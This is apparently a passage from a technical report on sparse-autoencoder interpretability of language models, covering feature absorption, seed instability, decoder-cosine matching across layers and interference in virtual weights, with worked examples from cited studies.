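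The experimental evidence is mixed. *Feature Hedging* (2025) cites a comparison in which SAEs did worse than other methods at steering and detecting concepts. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, point to Golden Gate Claude, in which Anthropic steered its model coherently with one SAE feature. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, cite work on directions that track whether a model is familiar with a person or thing, and that can affect whether the model declines to answer or makes up facts.

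In *Model Directions, Not Words*, Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025) built topics from SAE features and used a steering vector for each topic to control what a model wrote about. This shows that thematic directions can steer a model, but not that any single feature steers well, since a topic draws on many features. The training loss doesn't select for features that steer, so only some will.

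### Why a repeated word is easier to keep

In the topic model, a theme contributes the same direction every time, because the derivation assumes away any variation within it. Ma and colleagues analysed what happens when that variation remains. Their subject was features that supposedly represent reasoning, but the mathematics is general. They write an activation as:

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is a stable cue, a direction present in every text of a certain kind. In reasoning text, it might come from a recurring word such as "wait". The vector g represents everything that varies between texts of that kind, such as their phrasing. It is random, has an average squared length of 1 and spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions. All k directions are at right angles to each other, and the dictionary is ideal, with one feature for each direction. The feature activations z minimise ‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

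With this dictionary, the penalty acts on each direction separately. It shrinks every coefficient by λ/2 and sets any that are smaller than λ/2 to zero. The cue therefore keeps a coefficient of a − λ/2, as long as a is larger than λ/2. For the variation, the theorem limits the expected squared length that remains:

E[z₂² + … + z_k²] ≤ b² · √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2)/u, where u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b)

Because u² is proportional to k − 1, the limit falls exponentially as the variation spreads over more directions. With λ and b both equal to 1, it gives:

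| Directions that share the variation | Typical coefficient | Most of the variation that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 48% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 5.4% |
| 64 | 0.125 | 0.007% |

Each row has the same total variation. Spreading it across more directions makes each coefficient smaller, and the penalty removes any coefficient below 0.5. A cue of the same overall size (a = 1) keeps a coefficient of 0.5, or 25% of its squared length, however many other directions there are. A cue of size 2 keeps a coefficient of 1.5.

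The effect is weaker for TopK dictionaries, which keep the cue at full strength unless K other coefficients are larger. The share of the variation that remains is at most K(2 log(2(k − 1)) + 2)/(k − 1), which falls much more slowly as k grows. With 16 active features, as in the public Pythia-70M dictionaries, this limit stays above 1, and so is uninformative, until the variation covers about 230 directions.

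Ma and colleagues offer the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as an account of real training. Its least realistic assumption is probably that phrasings are evenly spread, since some are much more common than others. A large dictionary can give a common phrase its own feature, so that representing the phrase takes one large coefficient instead of many small ones.

The theorem also favours stable directions, which don't have to be words. If the model uses the same "legal dispute" direction for every text about lawsuits, the dictionary should keep it as easily as it keeps "court". But if the model represents each dispute by a different combination of parties, claims and procedures, the word "court" may be the only part stable enough to get a feature. One dictionary can therefore contain both broad themes and word detectors. Word detectors may often be mistaken for broader features,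 since Ma and colleagues activated many supposed reasoning features by inserting a few words into unrelated text.

### Splitting and absorption

Sparsity has a different effect when one concept includes another. Suppose a model has a direction for "animal" and adds another for each species, so it uses both the animal and elephant directions to represent text about elephants. *Broken Latents*, which studies such pairs in toy models, calls "animal" the parent and "elephant" the child.

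A dictionary could represent this text with two active features, one for each direction. It could also store the sum of the two directions as a single "elephant" feature and leave "animal" inactive. The reconstruction is just as good, with one fewer active feature and a lower L1 penalty. If both directions have length 1 and are at right angles, the two separate activations add up to 2, while the combined direction needs an activation of only √2 (about 1.41).

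The result is called feature absorption. The "animal" feature is still active on lizards and cats, but unexpectedly not on elephants. A larger dictionary may treat lizards, cats and every other common animal the same way, until no general "animal" feature is left. That is an extreme case of feature splitting, the problem behind Drori's feature with 169 upstream links.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, produced absorption in a toy dictionary trained on artificial data with four directions. When the directions occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four. When one direction (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), the child's feature came to include the parent's direction, and the parent's feature stopped activating whenever the child was present.

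The researchers found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. One layer-3 feature is active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", where a feature for that word is active instead. The "short" feature's direction is about a fifth as close to the "starts with S" direction as the first feature's, but the "short" feature is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount. Setting the "short" feature to zero affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other feature. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

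Absorption can make a link misleading. "Plaintiff" nearly always appears in legal text, so a "plaintiff" feature may absorb a general legal direction while the broader "law" feature stays inactive. If D reads the legal direction, it will have a strong link from "plaintiff", even though that label describes only when the feature is active and not the legal direction it also writes. The diagram will make it look as if the model recognises lawsuits from particular words, when the model may have passed on a general legal signal that only the dictionary tied to the word. An ablation wouldn't reveal the mistake, because setting the "plaintiff" feature to zero would still lower D.

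### When broad and narrow directions both matter

In the example above, a better dictionary is at least possible, because the animal and elephant directions are separate parts of the activation. Interpretability researchers have debated a harder case, in which a model represents a thousand animals using only 50 attributes, such as size, furriness and tail length. "Elephant" is just a particular combination of attribute values. Some of the model's circuits read the elephant direction to retrieve facts about elephants. Others read an attribute directly, for example to predict whether a furry animal will trigger someone's allergies.

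Both sets of directions matter to the computation, but a dictionary can't hold both without double counting. The animal features add up to the whole activation, and so do the attribute features. Including all 1,050 features at the values the circuits read would make the reconstruction twice as large as the activation. Halving every value would correct the reconstruction, but the features' values would no longer match what the circuits read. A circuit that reads only the elephant direction would then seem to get half its input from "elephant" and half from the 50 attributes.

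Leaving out one set also has a drawback. If a dictionary contained only animals, a circuit that reads size would have small links from elephants, lizards, cats and every other animal. These links would share an obvious theme, but the diagram would be missing size, the one variable that explains them.

One objection is that the attributes are the real units, since this model can't distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with identical attributes. The reply is that a circuit for facts about elephants is much easier to understand if it reads one elephant direction than if it reads 50 attributes. The training loss can't settle this, because a model need not use the sparsest description of its activations, according to the replies under *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. Describing an elephant takes one active animal feature but could take dozens of attribute features, so a sparse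 dictionary would tend to learn animal features even if most circuits read attributes.

### Matryoshka dictionaries

*Learning Multilevel Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* addresses splitting and absorption, along with a related fault called composition, in which a dictionary merges distinct concepts such as "red" and "triangle" into one feature. A Matryoshka dictionary puts its features in a fixed order and adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested sets:

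loss = Σ β_j ‖x − x̂(j)‖²

Here x̂(j) is the reconstruction from the first m_j features alone, and β_j is the weight on that set's error. The smallest set has to reconstruct every text with only a few features, so those features need to be broad. If "animal" were inactive on text about elephants, the smallest set would reconstruct that text badly. The loss therefore discourages absorption.

*HiPACE* (2026) analyses this incentive in a simplified case where the smallest set contains one feature. If that feature aligns with the parent direction, each narrower feature only has to supply what the parent leaves out. Activating a narrower feature lowers the total loss if it removes more error than the penalty for one more active feature adds. However, the average activation also contains the children's directions, so the first feature could learn a mixture of parent and child directions unless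 some further assumption holds.

On SAEBench, a standard set of tests, Matryoshka dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B had much less absorption, splitting and composition than other designs, with competitive reconstruction, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They also tended to be the best or nearly the best at removing a chosen concept.

More recent work is less encouraging. *Tree SAE* (2026) reports that Matryoshka dictionaries recovered one artificial hierarchy correctly but couldn't fully reconstruct another, and that these dictionaries don't show which narrow features belong to which broad one. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested current dictionary designs on images in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* and found that absorption still damaged the hierarchies. They describe a "soft" form, in which the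 parent feature stays active but weakens as the child feature gets stronger. Soft absorption would be easy to miss in a list of top-activating texts, and it could make a link from "animal" look weaker for some species than for others.

Muchane and colleagues build the hierarchy into the dictionary. Each broad feature has its own small dictionary, whose features can be active only when the broad one is. "Corgi" then becomes "dog" plus a remainder. This design reconstructed Gemma 2-2B's activations better than a standard TopK dictionary. But it wouldn't solve the problem of the 50 attributes, because in that case "elephant" has no remainder to store.

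### How features change with the random seed

Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same model and data with different seeds and paired up their features. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features. Smaller dictionaries for Pythia-160M shared 42%. Across nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in one dictionary appeared in none of the others.

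ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK dictionaries. Longer training increased the overlap, and adding features reduced it.

Features found with only one seed were harder to interpret on average, but some had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary was labelled as active on characters inside longer words, often in foreign languages, but this label fit poorly. Whether a researcher finds a link to Supreme Court citations could therefore depend on the seed.

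Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared across them. Many features appeared in nearly every dictionary, a smaller group appeared in almost none, and few were in between. The average feature reappeared about 75% of the time, much more than the 30% for Llama, but the model and dictionaries were smaller and the matching rule considered only decoder directions.

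The unstable features, which reappeared at most 5% of the time, mostly responded to word fragments, punctuation and similar tokens. Their labels mentioned substrings in 38.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for the stable features, which reappeared at least 95% of the time. The stable features' labels mentioned phrases more often (32.0% against 4.1%). Removing stable features also harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. A link between two themes is therefore more likely to reappear when the seed changes than a link from a word fragment, although some stable features respond to single words.

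Few of the unstable features recurred individually across seeds, but as a group they covered much the same region of activation space each time, so they were not simply noise. Each dictionary seems to divide that region differently.

For a link to reappear with another seed, both of its features need counterparts. If each had an independent 30% chance of having one, only 9% of links would have both. The true share may be higher, because the most frequently active features are also the most often shared between seeds. Still, a researcher who retrained both dictionaries might not find U and D again. The original link could still be correct, since the new dictionary might divide the same directions into "appeals" and "civil courts" instead, but treating U as a single step in the model's computation would depend partly on chance. Claims about groups of related features are safer, and researchers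 can check them by training several dictionaries and seeing whether the same groups are linked.

A shared seed can also make layers look more alike than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in Gemma Scope, the team's public collection for Gemma 2, started from the same seed. They think earlier success in matching features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 probably depends on this. Laptev and colleagues extended that work in their feature-flow analysis of Gemma 2 2B, so the shared seed could also explain some of the resemblance they found. Repeating the comparison with a different seed at each layer would show how much remains.

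## What measures of similarity between features can and cannot show

To pair features across layers or training runs, researchers need a measure of how similar two features are. They can compare the directions the features write, the texts that activate them, or their effects on the model's output. A pair can score high on one measure and low on another, and none of the three tests whether the model computes one feature from the other.

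### Three measures

Suvorikova and colleagues define all three measures for dictionaries trained at the same place in a model. Take feature j from one dictionary and feature k from another. On input x they have activations h_j(x) and h_k(x), and their decoder directions d_j and d_k have length 1. The first measure is decoder cosine:

s_dec = d_j · d_k

Cosine similarity between two features' decoder vectors can be computed from the weights alone. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

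The second is co-activation, where E is the average over inputs:

ρ_act = E[h_j h_k] / √(E[h_j²] E[h_k²])

Suppose U, the "court" feature, has activations of 4, 4, 0 and 0 on four tokens, and D, the lawsuits feature, has activations of 3, 0, 3 and 0. The average product is 3 and the average squares are 8 and 4.5, so co-activation is 3/√(8 × 4.5), or 0.5. Doubling all of U's activations would not change co-activation, which is useful because features differ widely in how strongly they activate. Balcells and colleagues set their activity threshold relative to each feature's maximum for the same reason.

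Unlike an ordinary correlation, this formula doesn't subtract the averages, so two features that are active at a steady level on every token score close to 1, whatever they represent. The score also depends on the text. U and D would score high on a collection of court judgments and low on the sports pages.

The third measure, causal similarity, compares what happens to the output when a researcher removes each feature's contribution:

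e_j(x) = F(a(x) − h_j(x) d_j) − F(a(x))

s_caus = E[e_j · e_k] / √(E‖e_j‖² E‖e_k‖²)

Here a(x) is the model's activation at that place, and F is the part of the model that computes the logits from it. Two features score close to 1 if removing either one changes the same logits in the same proportions on the same inputs.

### Why direction and activity can disagree

Suvorikova and colleagues' first proposition is that decoder cosine and co-activation do not constrain each other. They prove it with two constructed cases in which the features reconstruct the activations perfectly.

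In one case, the model's activation always points along a single direction g, with varying strength z. One feature is active when z is at most 2, and the other when z is above 2. Both features have decoder direction g, so their decoder cosine is 1, but their co-activation is 0 because they are never active together.

In the other case, the activation is z(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are at right angles. One feature writes g₁ and the other writes g₂, both with activation z. The features are always active together in the same proportion, so their co-activation is 1, but their decoder cosine is 0.

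Feature splitting can produce something close to the first case. Suppose one dictionary has a broad law feature, while another has four narrow features that write the same direction, each active on a separate quarter of the legal text. Any two narrow features have a cosine of 1 and a co-activation of 0. The co-activation between the broad feature and a narrow one is the square root of the narrow feature's share of the broad feature's squared activation. Here that is √0.25, or 0.5, so co-activation alone would make the two look only moderately related.

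Absorption also lowers co-activation. In Suvorikova and colleagues' simplified model, if a "plaintiff" feature in the second dictionary absorbs 36% of the broad law feature's squared activation, the co-activation between the two dictionaries' law features falls from 1 to 0.8. The first dictionary's law feature then has a co-activation of 0.6 with the "plaintiff" feature.

Such extreme disagreement seems to be uncommon among features that already point in similar directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 features. For pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the cosine accounted for 87% of the variation in how similar their activations were. That doesn't tell us much about pairs with lower cosines, and links between different concepts are likely to be among those pairs. In an experiment on Gemma 2 27B, a researcher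 linked features at one layer if the activation of each helped to predict the other's, after allowing for the other candidate features. The strength of these links was only weakly correlated with cosine.

### Similar effects on the output

The second proposition connects the three measures. If a feature's contribution is small, removing it changes the output by roughly −h_j J d_j, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that converts a small change in the activation into a change in the output. If J is the same for every input, causal similarity in this linear approximation is a product:

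s_caus ≈ ρ_act × cos(J d_j, J d_k)

With the co-activation of 0.5 from the four-token example and a transformed cosine of 0.8, the causal similarity is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Because a cosine can't exceed 1, this pair's causal similarity can't exceed 0.5, however similar the features' effects are when both are active. In a real model, J varies with the input, so the limit is a weighted co-activation that gives more weight to inputs on which the features have larger effects.

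The cosine in the product can differ from the decoder cosine, because later layers can change the angle between two directions. They may turn two directions at right angles into the same change in the output, or two nearly identical directions into opposite changes. Suppose two features write u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v, where u and v are unit vectors at right angles. Their decoder cosine is 0.98. If the later layers remove u, only the v parts reach the output, and since these have opposite signs, the two features have opposite effects.

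The linear approximation can also fail for a large contribution. Suvorikova and colleagues give the example F(z) = z + Kz³. Its slope at zero is 1, so the approximation predicts that subtracting one unit will change the output by −1. The true change is −1 − K, or −11 if K is 10.

Even when causal similarity is measured exactly, it doesn't show that one feature depends on the other. Suppose two features at the same layer, for "plaintiff" and "sued", both raise the logit for "damages" on the same sentences. Their causal similarity would be high, although neither is upstream of the other. They might both act through D, which would make them two inputs to the same feature. Conversely, D could depend on U even though their effects on the output are quite different, because U also helps the model predict words about tennis.

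Applying these measures across layers requires further assumptions. Co-activation is easy to apply because it only compares activations on the same tokens. Causal similarity needs a separate F for each layer. Decoder cosine assumes that a direction has the same meaning at both layers. This is plausible for neighbouring points in the residual stream but less so for distant ones, because the model can move information to a new direction.

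### Matching features across layers

Researchers widely use decoder cosine similarity to link features across layers, largely because it requires no text. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) pairs every feature at one layer with exactly one feature at another, choosing the pairing that makes their weights most similar overall. It checks the pairs by measuring how often paired features are active together and by having a language model judge whether their labels mean the same thing.

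A one-to-one pairing gives every feature a partner, even when no feature in the other dictionary is close to it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that, across training runs, pairing by encoder direction and pairing by decoder direction can select the same partner even when both cosines are only moderate. Researchers therefore often set a minimum cosine. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 0.7, as Gerasimov and colleagues had done when comparing seeds. This is a fairly loose standard, because at a cosine of 0.7 only about half of each direction's squared length lies along the other.

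*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* matches each downstream feature to the upstream feature with the highest decoder cosine similarity. It doesn't require one-to-one pairs, so several downstream features can share an upstream match. Laptev and colleagues used matches to predict the residual stream after layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B from the features after layer 14, and the nearest matches explained more of the variance than one-to-one pairings did.

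Their three-way comparison, described earlier, also suggests where a feature in the residual stream came from:

| Best cosine before the layer | Best cosine with MLP or attention output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The stream carried the feature forward |
| High | High | The layer processed an existing feature |
| Low | High | The layer created the feature |
| Low | Low | Cosine does not explain it |

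To test whether the matches were causally relevant, Laptev and colleagues removed matched features at layers 6, 12 and 18 and checked whether the downstream feature became inactive. Removing the nearest match deactivated it much more often than removing one chosen at random from the five nearest, so the cosine ranking contains some information about dependence. But most downstream features became inactive only after the researchers removed every active match, and many stayed active even then, so some of their input must have come by routes that the matching missed.

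The matches were also useful for steering. Laptev and colleagues started with ten features for scientific concepts, traced their matches through the model, and weakened the whole set to keep a physics prompt from producing text about those concepts. Small changes spread over many layers suppressed the topic better than a change at one layer, according to scores from GPT-4o-mini. Strengthening matched features made a topic more prominent but could make the text less coherent.

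The researchers' chains of matched features may also explain some odd steering results. In earlier work, strongly activating a feature labelled as mentions of London had produced text about fashion. That feature's matches in the first half of the model had fashion-related labels. This is suggestive, but the researchers already knew about the fashion result when they read the labels.

A chain can keep its theme even when one of its links is a weak match. In one chain about particle physics, a feature at layer 7 has a cosine of only 0.3 with its nearest match in the previous residual stream, a feature for dark matter, but 0.82 with an MLP feature for datasets and measurements. All three labels are broadly scientific, so a reader could easily miss that most of the layer-7 direction matches the MLP feature rather than the dark matter feature.

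### Copies and their labels

Decoder cosine is better suited to finding duplicate features than to testing their causal use. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) defines redundant features as distinct features with nearly identical decoder directions, and argues that tests for redundancy should compare those directions. It treats causal use as a further question, because that depends on whether and how later layers use the feature.

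The single-token study by Cho and colleagues tested how well cosine similarity finds duplicate features across layers. For each feature, they measured how many standard deviations its similarity to its match in another layer was above that of random vector pairs. They then used sentence embeddings to compare the two features' labels. In GPT-2 small, label similarity averaged 0.682 for pairs more than 50 standard deviations above chance and 0.157 for pairs less than 5 above. In Gemma-2-2B, the averages were 0.61 and 0.32.

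Features that keep their direction also tend to keep their label. However, the most persistent pairs the researchers inspected were overwhelmingly features for proper names, such as "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott", whose labels at layers 5 and 6 referred to the same name. Each pair looks like the same word feature appearing in two dictionaries, as with "panic" earlier. The result supports using cosine to identify copies, but it doesn't show that cosine can detect a broad feature built from several narrower ones.

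Decoder cosine also affects how to interpret matching labels. If U and D had a decoder cosine of 0.95, their labels would probably agree because both described the same direction, so the agreement wouldn't be separate evidence that the model had computed anything between the two layers. If their cosine were 0.2, copying would be an unlikely explanation for a shared legal theme.

### When a near-perfect match is never active

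Decoder cosine leaves out the encoder, which determines when a feature is active. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) measured the consequences in a small artificial model that compresses 32 known features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained dictionaries on the model's activations and matched the true direction of each of those 22 features to the nearest decoder direction.

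Bal then presented inputs that contained only one true feature and removed the matching dictionary feature. The ablation specificity is the fall in the true feature's output divided by the average change in all the other outputs. A value near 1 means the removal changed all the outputs about equally, while a large value means it mainly changed the intended feature's output.

Across a good dictionary and a deliberately poor one combined, cosine similarity correlated with the logarithm of specificity at r = 0.657, accounting for about 43% of the variation. In a later run that separated the two dictionaries, the correlation was 0.859 for the good one and 0.471 for the poor one. Cosine similarity was therefore less informative for the poor dictionary, where a check was most needed. These two correlations cover only matches that were active when their true feature was present, so they leave out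 the worst failures.

In the later run, two of the good dictionary's 22 matches were never active on inputs containing their feature, despite cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998. The model had stored some pairs of features in opposite directions. The dictionary learned one decoder direction for each pair, and its encoder responded only to the feature on the positive side. Bal had ignored the sign of the cosine when matching, so the other feature also counted as matched. The signed cosine that Suvorikova and colleagues use would have been close to −1 and revealed the problem.

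The audit's headline figure of up to 77% inactive matches comes from the poor dictionary's first run, where 17 of 22 matches were inactive. But most of these had cosines below 0.90, the threshold Bal uses for a successful match. In the later run, 3 of the 18 matches above 0.90 were inactive.

Bal also tried the method on a public GPT-2 small dictionary. A real model has no known true directions, so Bal estimated directions for 83 concepts by comparing activations on prompts with and without each concept. Only seven concepts had a match with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those matches was never active when its concept was present. A single dictionary feature was the nearest match for eight concepts, with cosines from 0.30 to 0.70, so searching for the nearest match to law would have returned the same feature as searching for astronomy or cryptography.

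These rates are unreliable as estimates for links in large models because they come from a toy model and rely on indirect concept directions. But in large models too, a high cosine similarity between the decoder directions of U and D doesn't show that D's encoder responds to what U writes.

### Links that decoder cosine misses

Droste and colleagues tested how many strong effects a search by decoder cosine would find. They worked with three dictionaries around layer 8 of Pythia-160M and looked for triples of features:

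- a state feature s, in the residual stream before the layer
- an update feature u, in the output of the layer's MLP
- a target feature t, in the residual stream after the layer

They ran the model on 20 million tokens and scored each candidate triple by whether s and u together predicted more of t's activation than one would expect from each alone. Writing z for t's activation:

interaction score = (E[z | s, u] − E[z | s] − E[z | u] + E[z]) / std(z)

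A bar means "on tokens where these features are active". Suppose z averages 1 overall, 2 when s is active, 3 when u is active and 6 when both are. If the two features' contributions added up, the average with both active would be 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. The observed average is 2 higher, so if the standard deviation is 1, the interaction score is 2.

This score is still a form of co-activation, so Droste and colleagues followed it with an intervention. On tokens where s and u were both active, they subtracted u's contribution from the MLP output and recalculated t's activation. They called the effect strong if t's activation changed by at least two of its standard deviations, in either direction. Of the 262,735 triples that passed their filters, 38,125 (14.5%) had a strong effect.

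In 88.0% of those strong triples, the target's decoder cosine was below 0.7 with both the state feature and the update feature. In 62.1%, both cosines were below 0.4. A search that kept only high-cosine pairs would therefore have missed most of the strong effects.

High cosines were nevertheless informative when they occurred. The last row of this table follows from the researchers' counts:

| Triples tested in Pythia-160M | Number | Share with a strong effect |
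|---|---|---|
| All | 262,735 | 14.5% |
| Update–target cosine of at least 0.7 | 3,211 | 70.2% |
| Update–target cosine below 0.7 | 259,524 | 13.8% |

A strong effect is almost five times as likely among triples with a high cosine as among the triples overall, while a low cosine hardly changes the likelihood. Among candidates like these, a high cosine is therefore fair evidence that the update feature affects the target, but a low cosine is little evidence against it. The finding about low cosines doesn't apply to arbitrary pairs of features, because these triples had already passed filters for occurring together.

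Low cosines are common partly because a downstream feature can combine several upstream ones. Suppose a downstream feature D reads and writes the unweighted sum of the directions of n upstream features, all of equal length and at right angles to one another. D depends equally on all of them, but its cosine with each is only 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two upstream features, 0.58 for three and 0.32 for ten. The more words a thematic feature draws on, the less it resembles each word's feature. A cut-off of 0.7 therefore favours links in which one feature copies another, and would usually exclude those through which a model builds a theme from separate words.

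However, a "strong" effect can be a small change relative to the target feature's activation. A sparse feature is zero on nearly all tokens, so its standard deviation over all tokens is small. If a target had an activation of 10 on one token in a thousand and zero elsewhere, its standard deviation would be about 0.32. A fall from 10 to 9.3 would count as a strong effect, although the feature would have lost only 7% of its activation. Some of the 38,125 effects may be partial contributions of this kind.

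The main test also removes only the update feature, so it doesn't establish that the state feature matters. Droste and colleagues tested this in a smaller experiment on the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs of state and update features. Removing the state feature had a strong effect on the update feature in 91.9% of them. Most of these state features therefore influenced what the MLP wrote, even though state features usually had a cosine close to zero with the target. Because the experiment used only the highest-ranked pairs, it doesn't show how common this is among features in general.

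A partial check on Gemma-3-4B gave a weaker version of the main result. The researchers tested the 30,000 highest-ranked of 231,198 triples between layers 21 and 22 and found 12,139 strong effects. Both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6% of these, and below 0.4 in 18.9%. Ranking the triples by update–target cosine instead put 68.2% of the strong effects in the top 30,000, compared with 13.8% for state–target cosine. Decoder cosine was thus a much better guide in Gemma, at least for what the MLP writes directly. The two experiments differ in model, layer, dictionaries and selection of triples, so we can't tell which of these made the difference.

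## Reading links from the model's weights

Decoder cosine compares what two features write, while a virtual weight compares what the upstream feature writes with what the downstream feature reads. A virtual weight therefore describes a route by which the upstream feature could affect the downstream one. However, any two features joined by such a route have a virtual weight, even if they are unrelated, and some of the largest weights serve no useful function.

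### Deriving the virtual weight

Suppose U and D are transcoder features at the same token, with U in an earlier layer. Before the cut-off, D's score is:

score = e_D · x + b_D

Here e_D is D's encoder direction, b_D is its bias, and x is the residual stream at the point where D reads it. Because x is a sum of everything the earlier layers have written, each item in the sum makes its own contribution to the score. U writes its activation times its decoder direction, a_U d_U, so it contributes:

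e_D · (a_U d_U) = a_U (d_U · e_D)

The dot product d_U · e_D is the virtual weight, V. If d_U is (1, 0) and e_D is (0.5, 0.9), then V is 0.5. An activation of 4 in U therefore adds 2 to D's score, as in the earlier lawsuits example.

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the same derivation for image models, with transcoders that keep the 1,024 highest-scoring features. Only the scores add up in this way, so U can raise D's score without activating D.

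A cross-layer transcoder feature writes to several layers, so Ameisen and colleagues sum the decoder directions it writes before D reads the stream, then take the dot product of this sum with e_D.

If U and D are at different tokens, the contribution is the product of U's activation, the attention weight and the weight through the head, as given earlier. The weight through the head is O d_U · e_D, where O is the head's fixed linear map. A route can also pass through several heads in turn, and their attention weights and maps then multiply together. Ameisen and colleagues add up the contributions of all such routes to get a link in an attribution graph. Because the attention weights change from text to text, no single number describes the link in general.

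A link is harder to read from the weights when there is an MLP between the two features, because its strength depends on the activations. If a neuron computes ReLU(a_U − 3), a small rise in a_U has no effect when a_U is 2 and its full effect when a_U is 4. With transcoders, a route through the MLP becomes two links with a feature in between.

To make the direct effects exactly linear on one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention weights, the MLP outputs, and the normalisation denominators. The denominators matter because most models rescale the residual stream before each block, and if the rescaling halves the vector, it also halves U's contribution. A virtual weight therefore measures how much D's score would change if U rose by one unit and nothing else in the model responded. It leaves out U's effects through other features and on the attention weights.

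### How unrelated features acquire large weights

Superposition gives unrelated features virtual weights. For example, suppose a model stores five unrelated features in a two-dimensional space, with their directions spread evenly like the points of a pentagon, and each feature reads from the same direction it writes to. Each direction has length 1, so the virtual weight between two features is the cosine of the angle between them.

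| Feature | Angle from "court" | Virtual weight from "court" |
|---|---|---|
| "court" | 0° | 1 |
| "recipe" | 72° | 0.31 |
| "violin" | 144° | −0.81 |
| "harbour" | 216° | −0.81 |
| "enzyme" | 288° | 0.31 |

These weights exist only because five directions can't all be at right angles to one another in a plane, but a researcher who read them as a circuit would conclude that the feature for courts promotes the one for recipes and suppresses the one for violins.

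The model can tolerate them as long as the features rarely occur together. If every feature has a bias of −0.31 and "court" is activated at a strength of 1, the scores of "recipe" and "enzyme" fall to zero, the other two are negative, and only "court" remains active, at 0.69. But if "court" and "violin" are both present, they each score 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12 and become inactive. "Recipe" receives 0.31 from each of them and ends up at 0.31 after the bias, so the only active feature represents something that isn't in the text.

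Real models have far more dimensions, so a typical chance overlap is much smaller. Two random directions in 256 dimensions have a cosine of around 0.06. But the largest chance overlap grows with the size of the dictionary. Among a million random upstream directions, the largest cosine with a given downstream direction would be about 0.3, and a researcher who sorts the weights by size will see that pair first.

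### Two definitions of interference

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, introduced a small network that compresses its inputs into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) take a toy network previously used to study how features share space and treat it as a circuit. The matrix WᵀW holds the virtual weights from each input feature to each output feature. The ideal circuit copies every input to its own output, so any weight between two different features is interference. When they trained the network fully with each feature active a quarter of the time, the angles between features were 72° and 144°, as in a regular pentagon.

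Their July 2025 note is informal, and they express low confidence in all of it. In their main version of the copying network, 100 features share 20 dimensions, and each feature is active 2% of the time. In two training runs from different random seeds, the real weights were clearly positive, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other.

In this network, the real weights are also mostly larger than the interference weights, so a simple size threshold would work fairly well. Size separates the two less well in real models. In an earlier language model, Anthropic had found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, and the feature's real and interference weights overlapped in size. To reproduce this overlap, Olah and colleagues trained a network to imitate a known circuit, y = ReLU(Ax + v), with 128 features compressed into 16 dimensions.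 The matrix A has eight blocks of 16 features, with only a tenth of the possible connections within each block and none between blocks.

They consider two definitions of an interference weight:

- The difference between the weight the model has and the ideal weight it would have if superposition weren't forcing features to share dimensions.
- A weight that doesn't help the model. To find out, a researcher removes that one weight and measures the change in the loss, ΔL. If the loss rises, the weight is real.

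The definitions can give different results. If the ideal weight is 0.8 and the actual weight is 0.5, the missing 0.3 is interference under the first definition, while the whole weight is real under the second because removing it does harm. If the ideal weight is zero but a weight of 0.2 corrects an error elsewhere, all of it is interference under the first definition and none of it is under the second.

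The choice of definition matters for features that share a theme. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) studies networks like that of Elhage and colleagues with inputs that tend to occur together. The networks can place the directions of such features close together, so that the overlap strengthens the right signal. Features with related meanings then form clusters, especially when the space is small or when training penalises large weights. "Plaintiff" might therefore have a positive weight to "lawsuit" just because the two occur in the same texts. This weight is interference by the first definition, since the ideal circuit would copy each feature separately, but real by the second, because it improves the reconstruction.

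Olah and colleagues also tried the opposite case, in which features from two groups of 100 never occur together. Each input activated two features from one group. The weights between groups were more widely spread than those within a group, and some were very large and negative. This is probably because a negative weight does harm only when both features are present. If "court" and "violin" never appear in the same text, a weight of −0.81 between them does no harm, because the ReLU already sets "violin" to zero. The largest negative weights in a language model may therefore connect subjects that never appear together, even though these weights look as if one subject suppresses the other.

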